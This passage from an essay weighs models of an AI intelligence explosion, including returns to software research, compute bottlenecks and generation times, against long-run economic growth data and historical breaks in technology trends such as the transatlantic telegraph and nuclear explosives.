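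If software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, λ/β is 2. Eth and Davidson estimate the growth in software efficiency from studies of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen.

| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running the system | 15 months |
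| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Language translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go | Training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Large language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months (95% range 5 to 14) |
| Large language models since November 2021 | Cost of running the system | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts λ/β above 1 and leads to accelerating progress in their model.

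But these studies cover fields where progress was fast enough to attract attention. Eth and Davidson also cite a survey of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the classes saw almost no gain on large problems over several decades. Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think have added more to the usefulness of AI than efficiency gains in old ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a more cautious survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found it possible that returns are high enough for a singularity but described the evidence as mixed and imperfect.

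Counting only people as research effort also attributes all progress to them, but AI companies rapidly increased the computing power they used for experiments in the same years. If those experiments produced part of the progress, the estimate of λ/β is too high.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with a new idea for training a model has to test it, and tests use computing power. When the number of AI researchers multiplies and the computers stay the same, each researcher gets fewer experiments. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which here measures how easily research labor can stand in for computing power. Whitfill and Wu write research effort F as

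F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power for research, L is labor and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Take equal weights and a hundredfold increase in labor with K fixed. Research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and only 1.98-fold if σ is 0.5. In that last case, even an infinite number of AI researchers could do no more than double research effort. This changes the condition for a singularity:

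| How labor and computing power combine | Condition for a singularity |
|---|---|
| Labor easily replaces computing power (σ above 1) | λ is larger than β |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | (1−γ)λ is larger than β |
| Labor needs computing power to be useful (σ below 1) | β is below 0 |

A β below 0 would mean ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

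They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If labs responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two can probably be substituted for each other easily. This method gave σ = 2.58, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the case in which an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the training run for a leading model. Such experiments got more expensive even though each calculation got cheaper, because leading models grew so quickly. When they measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, they got σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers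 are useless without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, so an estimate of how labs respond to changes in that number is close to meaningless. Whitfill and Wu admit that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the size of models.

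A calculation for the intermediate case appears in an automatically generated summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. It uses growth rates of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for researchers and 1.1 for software, with a weight of two thirds on computing power. Dividing software growth by researcher growth alone gives λ/β of about 1.3, but counting both inputs lowers it to about 0.96. Since AI would multiply only the labor, which has a weight of one third, the effective return is about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1. This result depends most on the weight of two thirds, and the article calls for experiments to test such assumptions, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

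Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement raises the effective computing power for research and for training in the same proportion, so the leading models get better too and the number of near-frontier experiments does not change. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore works only if researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. AI systems might also learn more from each experiment by choosing and designing it more carefully.

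AI research could also accelerate greatly before a bottleneck stops the acceleration. With equal weights, unlimited labor could raise research effort 512-fold if σ is 0.9, but only twofold if σ is 0.5. Neither value allows a singularity, but a 512-fold increase would transform AI research.

AI research could also run short of inputs other than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor for tasks that AI cannot do, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train their successors. A shortage of any of these could reduce how much a more capable AI improves algorithms.

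### The time each round takes

All the formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system immediately began designing a slightly better one. But developers have to design, train and test each new system, which can take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that these delays make a singularity much harder to reach.

He begins with the continuous case and replaces kA^r with any function f(A). The time it takes to climb from A₀ to infinity is then

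t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. The total is 1 for f(A) = A², starting at A = 1, but infinite for f(A) = A ln A, which gives double exponential growth. On that curve, squaring A always takes the same time, so going from 100 to 10,000 takes as long as going from 10,000 to 100 million. Ord thinks growth could follow this curve if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

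Ord then replaces continuous change with separate rounds of improvement:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, successive rounds raise the level to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is approximately double exponential growth. But if each round takes a year, no formula for f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, such as a week.

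The time that one round takes is the generation time, T. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- Capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

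Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. These times shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by a huge factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years. Capability then becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

A shrinking doubling time therefore does not guarantee a singularity. In the sequence that reaches 3,263,442 after five rounds, capability doubles faster each year, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes a year. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later training by trial and error.

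### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion that works by shortening the generation time. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research that keeps Moore's law going. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

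Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times still add up to a finite total. With a first generation of two years, the process reaches infinity after about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

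Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still have to manufacture and install the new machines.

| Time from the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 |
| 6 years | no value | 8,192 |

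The two paths are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the path with a minimum doubles four times a year, growing 16-fold annually. This is ordinary exponential growth, so there is no singularity, but each year brings as many doublings as eight years did at the original pace. In this example, the level never jumps by more than one doubling, but the growth rate rises from 41% to 1,500% a year in less than four years. That is a takeoff in the sense of an abrupt change in the growth rate.

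Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient training could keep shortening the generation time of AI systems, since a system that needs less computing power could take less time to train. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot also use all of it to train a better model. Ord expects the generation time to reach some minimum in any case. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI better at research, so improvements would soon run out. Designing better training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades.

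He thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
- AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
- The generation time reaches its minimum. Capability keeps growing exponentially, but much faster than before.
- Capability approaches a limit, and the curve levels off like any other S-curve.

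The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor increases, growth stays super-exponential but without a singularity, and if each round adds a fixed amount, growth is linear. The final limit could also be much lower than the greatest possible intelligence, because existing types of chips, neural networks or training data might stop yielding improvements first.

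This sequence combines several accounts of long-run progress. It starts with steady exponential growth, accelerates like Roodman's curve, settles into something like one of Hanson's growth modes and ends on an S-curve. An observer during the acceleration could not tell from the data whether a singularity was coming, because that depends on how returns and generation times change later. For example, if the monthly growth rate went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in equal steps, growth would be super-exponential but would not lead to a singularity.

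### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad disputes the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and approach the human level, but argues that nobody has shown why intelligence would then grow so fast for so long. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, so an explosion within months would require much faster growth.

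He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four more reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find. A single step that nobody can speed up may slow the whole process. Physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, will restrict hardware. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs.

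Ideas can get harder to find without ruling out an abrupt acceleration, and models of AI research already account for this difficulty through β. Moore's law even supports the case for acceleration. Each doubling of chip density needed only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also generated that much extra effort, the feedback would have sustained exponential growth, and a larger increase would have accelerated it. Although β may be much higher for research on AI software, an 18-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion.

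How performance compares with computing power depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, which Ord notes are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale measures how much better a system has become at AI research, and Thorstad is right to ask defenders of an intelligence explosion for one that does. Models based on efficiency partly avoid this problem, because doubling a system's efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same hardware, however intelligence is defined. But these models predict more AI labor, and a prediction of greater intelligence needs a further argument.

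Physical limits on hardware also matter less when the gains come from software, although software has limits too. Even if growth eventually levels off, it could first accelerate through a thousandfold or millionfold improvement, with enormous consequences. Past growth also makes the idea of an acceleration less extraordinary. The transitions to farming and industry raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold, although both took far longer than an intelligence explosion would.

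Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth stays as slow, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This rules out a singularity, and probably also the leap to godlike intelligence that he criticizes, but not a dangerous acceleration. Ord uses a tenfold speedup as his example of a dangerous acceleration, because it would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

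Such a speedup might not last. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every six months, AI multiplies research output by ten, and neither AI nor additional people provide any further boost. With β at 0.75, the growth rate would fall back to its original value after software had become about 22 times as efficient. That would take a little over ten months, compared with more than two years at the original pace.

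## What the long-run economic data can settle

The transitions to farming and industry make another acceleration seem possible, but nobody measured world economic growth at the time. Modern censuses began in the late 18th century and became common only in the 19th. Researchers have had to reconstruct population and output for most of the past 12,000 years from fragmentary evidence. Those reconstructions strongly affect whether history looks like a steady exponential, a single hyperbola or a few growth modes.

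### How researchers estimated the early figures

Most long-run series trace back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examines how they arrived at their numbers. McEvedy and Jones gave populations for Burma back to 400 BC, although the only counts they cited were a tally of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward. They also gave early estimates for Germany, while admitting that there were almost no data before the late Middle Ages.

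McEvedy and Jones often started from the first census and worked backward. This works well with good records. For England, historians started from the 1841 census and used births, deaths and migration to estimate the population of every year back to 1541. McEvedy and Jones rarely had such records and often seem to have picked a round number for growth. In their account, England gained 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 in the next 50 years. They also gave similar places identical growth rates and guessed populations from how many people they thought an economy could support.

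They defended their low figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted an exponential curve better. Anyone who uses their figures to test whether early growth was exponential is therefore partly testing an assumption built into those figures.

Other population series agree with McEvedy and Jones's mainly because they draw on it. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer took most of his estimates from McEvedy and Jones. The economist Angus Maddison, who compiled a widely used database of world output and population, also relied heavily on their figures for the years before 1500. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, though some changes were large, such as doubling the estimate of Peru's population in the year 1000.

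Early output figures add little information beyond population estimates. Roodman explains that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so early output is mostly a population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant income. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated missing incomes from the relationship between income and population growth that he observed from about 1850 to 1950. This method assigns higher output to periods when population grew faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly linearly with the size of the economy, as they would under hyperbolic growth, but his method may have created part of that pattern.

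### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tests Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. He compares this with the possibility that growth sped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

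A single wrong population estimate could make steady growth look like acceleration. Kremer's figure of 170 million people in AD 1 implies that population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC until then and 0.075% a year from then until 1700. If the population in AD 1 was instead 294 million, it grew 0.043% a year in both periods. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of the critique in his comments on Garfinkel's post, finds it plausible that the figure for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two or more.

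Garfinkel fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's to population:

growth rate = a·P^b

where P is population and a is a constant. Growth is exponential if b is 0, and Kremer's claim requires b to be 1. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel got a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value. When he gave more weight to figures that cover longer periods, b came out above zero for most of the record. This result depended mainly on one figure for 10,000 to 5000 BC, around the beginning of farming.

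Including the Industrial Revolution raises b, but this doesn't show that growth had been accelerating before it. Suppose population did not grow until 1700 and then grew 2% a year. A regression on the whole period would give a b well above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date remains such as charcoal and bones, and interpret more remains from a period as a sign of a larger population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly use this kind of evidence to study prehistoric growth rates in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. In several regional studies, Garfinkel saw bursts of growth followed by stable or shrinking populations. The researchers who did these studies often linked the bursts to the start of intensive farming, which suggests separate changes in the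 pace of growth.

But the bursts came at different times in different regions, and people leave different remains when their way of life changes. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are practically useless for this question.

### Roodman's reply

Roodman replied that the important question is whether the power b (his B) is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value leads to a finite-time singularity. If b is 0.3, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 23%. Starting from 2% a year, growth would still become infinite in the formula after 167 years.

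Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His range for the data up to 1700 includes both 0 and 0.3, so we cannot tell from the pre-industrial record whether growth was exponential or moderately hyperbolic. The record is evidence only against Kremer's stronger claim, and the data are poor even for that.

Roodman also objected that people often compare curves without specifying what errors they expect. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. But if the errors should be random and independent, several data points in a row above the curve suggest that it has the wrong shape.

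### Testing Roodman's model on later periods

Roodman applied this kind of test to his own model. He fitted it to world output up to 1700, simulated many possible paths from then to 1820, and checked where actual output fell among them. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the range of simulations.

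Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions from Roodman's model. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the data he used by then included some of the faster industrial growth. With 14 independent results, three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur only about 1% of the time. The four results since 1990 were all low, and Roodman notes that the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the last 50 years than his model predicts. When he fits the model to the whole record, most figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but this is a much easier test because the model was fitted to those same figures.

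The order of these errors favors separate changes of pace. If the growth rate rises quickly and then levels off, a hyperbola fitted to earlier data will predict too little growth during the rise and too much afterward. Roodman himself concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past. Hanson's fitted growth modes also match recent decades poorly, because they implied that industrial growth would keep speeding up.

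Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fits simple hyperbolas to Maddison's data, using the fact that 1 divided by a hyperbolically growing quantity falls in a straight line over time. He concludes that growth followed these curves until about 1950, with no break or unusual acceleration. But his parameters make world population infinite in the mid-2040s and world output infinite in 1979, so a curve that fits the data up to 1950 can fail completely within the next 30 years.

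Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses world output figures for the same two thousand years and dates the take-off to about 1700. He looks for the level of output above which the figures follow a power law. He also predicts that growth will end in less than 400 years, but he bases this on thermodynamic limits, so the growth record itself cannot show it.

### One long acceleration or a few changes of pace

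Garfinkel favors an explanation based on separate changes partly because foraging, farming and industrial economies worked so differently. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants, which fed people and working animals. Organized research played almost no part in their growth. He also points out that some modern countries have stagnated under bad institutions and then grown quickly once those obstacles disappeared.

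Garfinkel describes one possible explanation of the industrial change, from the economist Robert Allen. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines, and cheap coal made those machines worth running. Growth that began with trade could then continue through invention and spread to other countries.

Christiano thinks a continuous but noisy acceleration is more likely. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. After 1500, when the data are better, growth sped up over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. If many separate causes drove growth, he sees no reason to expect an abrupt change unless they all changed together.

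Garfinkel answers that these causes may have influenced each other, and that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration. Some of the growth after 1500 may have come from a one-time event, the arrival of potatoes and corn from the Americas. He considers the two explanations about equally plausible. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, also finds the evidence ambiguous but thinks it fits accelerating growth reasonably well.

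Roodman's tests strengthen the case for separate changes in the industrial period. They provide little evidence about earlier acceleration, because better statistical methods cannot make up for missing population counts.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The best evidence for exponential progress comes from the past two centuries, which have the best records. Roodman reports that US income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which adds up to roughly a 29-fold increase, or almost five doublings, by 2019. This growth continued as electricity replaced steam power and, later, as computers spread.

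World output rose about a hundredfold over the same period. With Roodman's B of 0.55, that increase would have made its growth rate about 12 times as high. Income growth in the leading economy did not accelerate nearly that much.

World economic growth did speed up, partly because industrial growth spread to more countries. If countries producing a fifth of world output grow 2% a year and the rest do not grow, world output grows 0.4% a year. Once every country grows 2% a year, so does the world, even though the leading countries have not sped up. This acceleration ends when the other countries have caught up. The end of catch-up, together with slower population growth, is why a conventional forecast has world economic growth settling at 2.5% a year or less this century.

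Steady growth in the leading economy since 1820 is stronger evidence against a smooth hyperbola than its short duration suggests. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises with each doubling of output, however long the doubling takes. World output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, and more than six of those doublings came after 1820. Still, two centuries are less than 2% of the time since 10,000 BC, so the steady growth might be a temporary pause in a longer acceleration, which Roodman thinks is hard to rule out.

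Steady modern growth supports an exponential forecast for the coming decades, but it is much weaker evidence against another abrupt change in the growth rate. In Hanson's account, farming increased world output about 190-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. An economist living after the first six doublings could have described farming growth as slow and steady without knowing that industry was coming. Steady growth today likewise cannot show that the present growth mode is the last.

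### Why extending a curve is not enough

The same record allows very different forecasts:

| How to read the record | What follows for world output |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2.5% a year | About seven times its 2019 level by 2100 |
| Roodman's hyperbola | Infinite in the formula around 2047 |
| Hanson's growth modes | Steady growth until a new mode begins, then doublings within weeks |

These forecasts differ far more than the curves fitted to past data. Fitting the curves more precisely cannot fully solve this problem, because a curve does not show whether the process behind it will continue.

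*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. Von Foerster's population formula failed similarly, giving about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, roughly 25 times the actual number.

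Von Foerster's curve still fitted almost all of history when richer families began having fewer children, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology. A forecast of renewed acceleration therefore needs both a curve that fits the past and a mechanism that would restore such a loop.

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical and concern the history and future of technology more than AI itself. They stress the time frame people choose and the path they expect progress to follow. This is largely true of disputes about the long-run growth curve. Data starting in 1820 show steady growth in the leading economy, but data starting in 10,000 BC show a huge acceleration. Garfinkel and Christiano know the same evidence, but Garfinkel gives more weight to historians' accounts and Christiano to simpler models.

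Their argument is less convincing for claims about mechanisms, because researchers can study those without knowing how many people were alive in AD 1. They can measure whether ideas are getting harder to find, whether richer countries have fewer children, and whether AI systems can do the work of researchers.

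## What happened when one technology replaced another

Records of individual technologies are far better than estimates of ancient population. They can also show whether a trend continues when one technology replaces another, as defenders of exponential progress expect, or sometimes breaks.

### Measuring a break in years of progress

A tenfold improvement within a decade would be ordinary for computers but very unusual for bridges, so researchers divide the size of a jump by the technology's previous yearly progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800 units, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

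On an exponential trend with growth rate g, the division uses logarithms:

years of progress = ln(new level / old level) / ln(1 + g)

When a technology improves by 10% a year, a 2.6-fold jump equals ten years of progress. A tenfold jump equals 78 years of progress at 3% a year, 24 years at 10% and 9 years at 30%, so a jump of the same size breaks a slow trend much more easily than a fast one.

The answer also depends on the curve the researcher expected. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

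This measure captures only jumps in level. To find an abrupt change in the growth rate, researchers have to compare the rates before and after it.

### Trends that outlasted their technologies

Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), follow a function, such as storing, moving or converting energy, through all the technologies people have used for it, because data on one type of machine cannot show what happens when something better replaces it. Their energy data cover more than 100 years. They had already used this approach for information, where the storage series runs from punched cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks.

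Performance rose roughly exponentially in both information technology (19% to 37% a year) and energy technology (3% to 13% a year). Neither field showed jumps in capability, even when one technology displaced another on a large scale, or clear signs that progress was leveling off. One proposed explanation for part of the gap between the fields is that engineers can split an information system into parts and improve each one separately, whereas energy losses make the parts of an engine depend on one another.

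The lack of jumps is stronger evidence of steady progress in energy than in information. A sudden gain of 34% equals ten years of progress at 3% a year, but at 37% a year it takes a 23-fold gain, so even a vastly better storage device might not stand out. Koh and Magee also chose functions that people have wanted to improve for over a century, so their sample leaves out fields that people abandoned or where nothing replaced an exhausted technology.

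Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalyzed the information data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six series, three for performance and three for performance per dollar, five of which start in the 19th century. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and treated each year's deviation from the line as independent. Nagy and colleagues allowed deviations to persist from one year to the next, and in effect estimated the returns parameter r instead of assuming it was 1.

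In all six series r was above 1, and they could reject a constant growth rate. They then compared a hyperbola with a double exponential and with a pair of exponentials that meet at a point where the growth rate changes but the level does not jump. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, the pair of exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve fit best, and the dates of the hyperbolas' singularities were too uncertain to mean much.

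Koh and Magee's result largely holds despite this, because a trend can get steeper without jumping. New information technologies kept improvement going, but not at a constant percentage rate. These six series can't show whether the growth rate rose gradually or abruptly. They are also a poor guide to technology in general, because information technology is famous for its fast progress.

### How well exponential forecasts worked

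A curve that fits past data may still predict badly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, tested several formulas on 62 technologies by fitting them only to data available at earlier dates and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. The experience curve predicted best. A simple exponential in time was almost as good, because production of most of these technologies had also grown roughly exponentially.

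Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a drift. Each year cost falls by an average percentage plus or minus a random shock, and later years start from wherever the shock left it. If shocks have a typical size K and are independent, a forecast for τ years ahead that uses m years of data has a typical error, in logarithms, of

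K √(τ + τ²/m)

Under the square root, the τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average pace, an error that grows with each year of the forecast.

For a technology whose cost has fallen 10% a year for 20 years, with K at 0.1, the typical error in a forecast five years ahead is a factor of about 1.3. Twenty years ahead, the central forecast is 12% of today's cost and the typical error is a factor of 1.9, which gives a range of about 6% to 23%. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks in successive years to be correlated, which makes errors larger. When they tested the method on past data for 53 technologies, the errors were spread about as widely as their theory predicted.

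Exponential forecasts are therefore useful, though their margins of error widen quickly. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement, and a product that failed early leaves no long price series to test. Both studies show that a technology that has been improving steadily will probably keep improving for a while, but they provide much less evidence about whether a successor will arrive when it stops.

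In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found long periods without improvement followed by sudden steps, so a plateau was a poor sign that a technology had reached its limit. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, and others never did. These patterns differ from the standard picture, in which a new technology starts below the old one, rises along a single S-curve and overtakes it once.

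The sample is small, with only fourteen technologies from a few mostly computer-related markets, but the result is consistent with smooth long-run trends. If many technologies improve in steps at different times, the best available performance can still rise fairly evenly. Irregular S-curves make the next replacement harder to predict, but they don't contradict the claim that replacements happen.

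### A search for broken trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for exceptions to steady progress in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from bridges and ships to explosives and superconductors. Its researchers counted any jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

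| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years of progress | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

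Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones (AI Impacts, 2019), so this share is best read as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Koh and Magee's sample probably understates how common jumps are, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A single feature can jump if someone is willing to sacrifice other features for it. In the First World War, German engineers built the Paris Gun, which fired shells to a height of about 25 miles when the previous known record was about one mile. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the gun had a small payload and a barrel that wore out quickly, and it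 could not hit anything smaller than a city.

In 1858, the first telegraph cable under the Atlantic broke the trend in how quickly a short message could cross the ocean. Ships took more than a week, so the cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But it needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts also tracked the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance they could send it. That measure rose from 1840 to 2015, through telegraph wires and optical fiber, without a ten-year jump.

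A jump sometimes marks the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterward it rose 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and it has exceptions. Egyptian builders raised the record height of structures to 146.5 meters within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. After the *Great Eastern*, apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

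### How smooth progress can produce a jump

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew it nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump equaled roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate, yet aircraft had been improving step by step since 1903. Grace attributes the jump to range. Aircraft had long been faster than ships, but they could not shorten the crossing until they could fly its roughly 1,600 miles.

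A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ships and planes both start at 25 knots, ships get 1% faster each year, and planes get 10% faster but need 16 years to gain enough range to cross the ocean. The first plane to cross flies at 115 knots, while the fastest ship travels at 29. That jump equals 137 years of progress at the ships' rate, even though each technology improved at a constant percentage rate throughout.

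Missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. An unpowered projectile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest aircraft in the record until then had crossed at 288 knots. The first intercontinental missile therefore had to jump centuries ahead of the trend. Someone who had tracked rocket speeds separately could have predicted the jump.

Progress is smooth within each technology, but a measure that covers both breaks from its trend when the faster-growing one becomes usable. So defenders of exponential progress and people who expect discontinuities can both be right about the same event. A replacement keeps the trend going only if the new technology starts near the old one's level and then improves at a similar rate.

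### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the AI Impacts data. The usual measure of an explosive is its power relative to the same weight of TNT. Before nuclear weapons, the best value had risen from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

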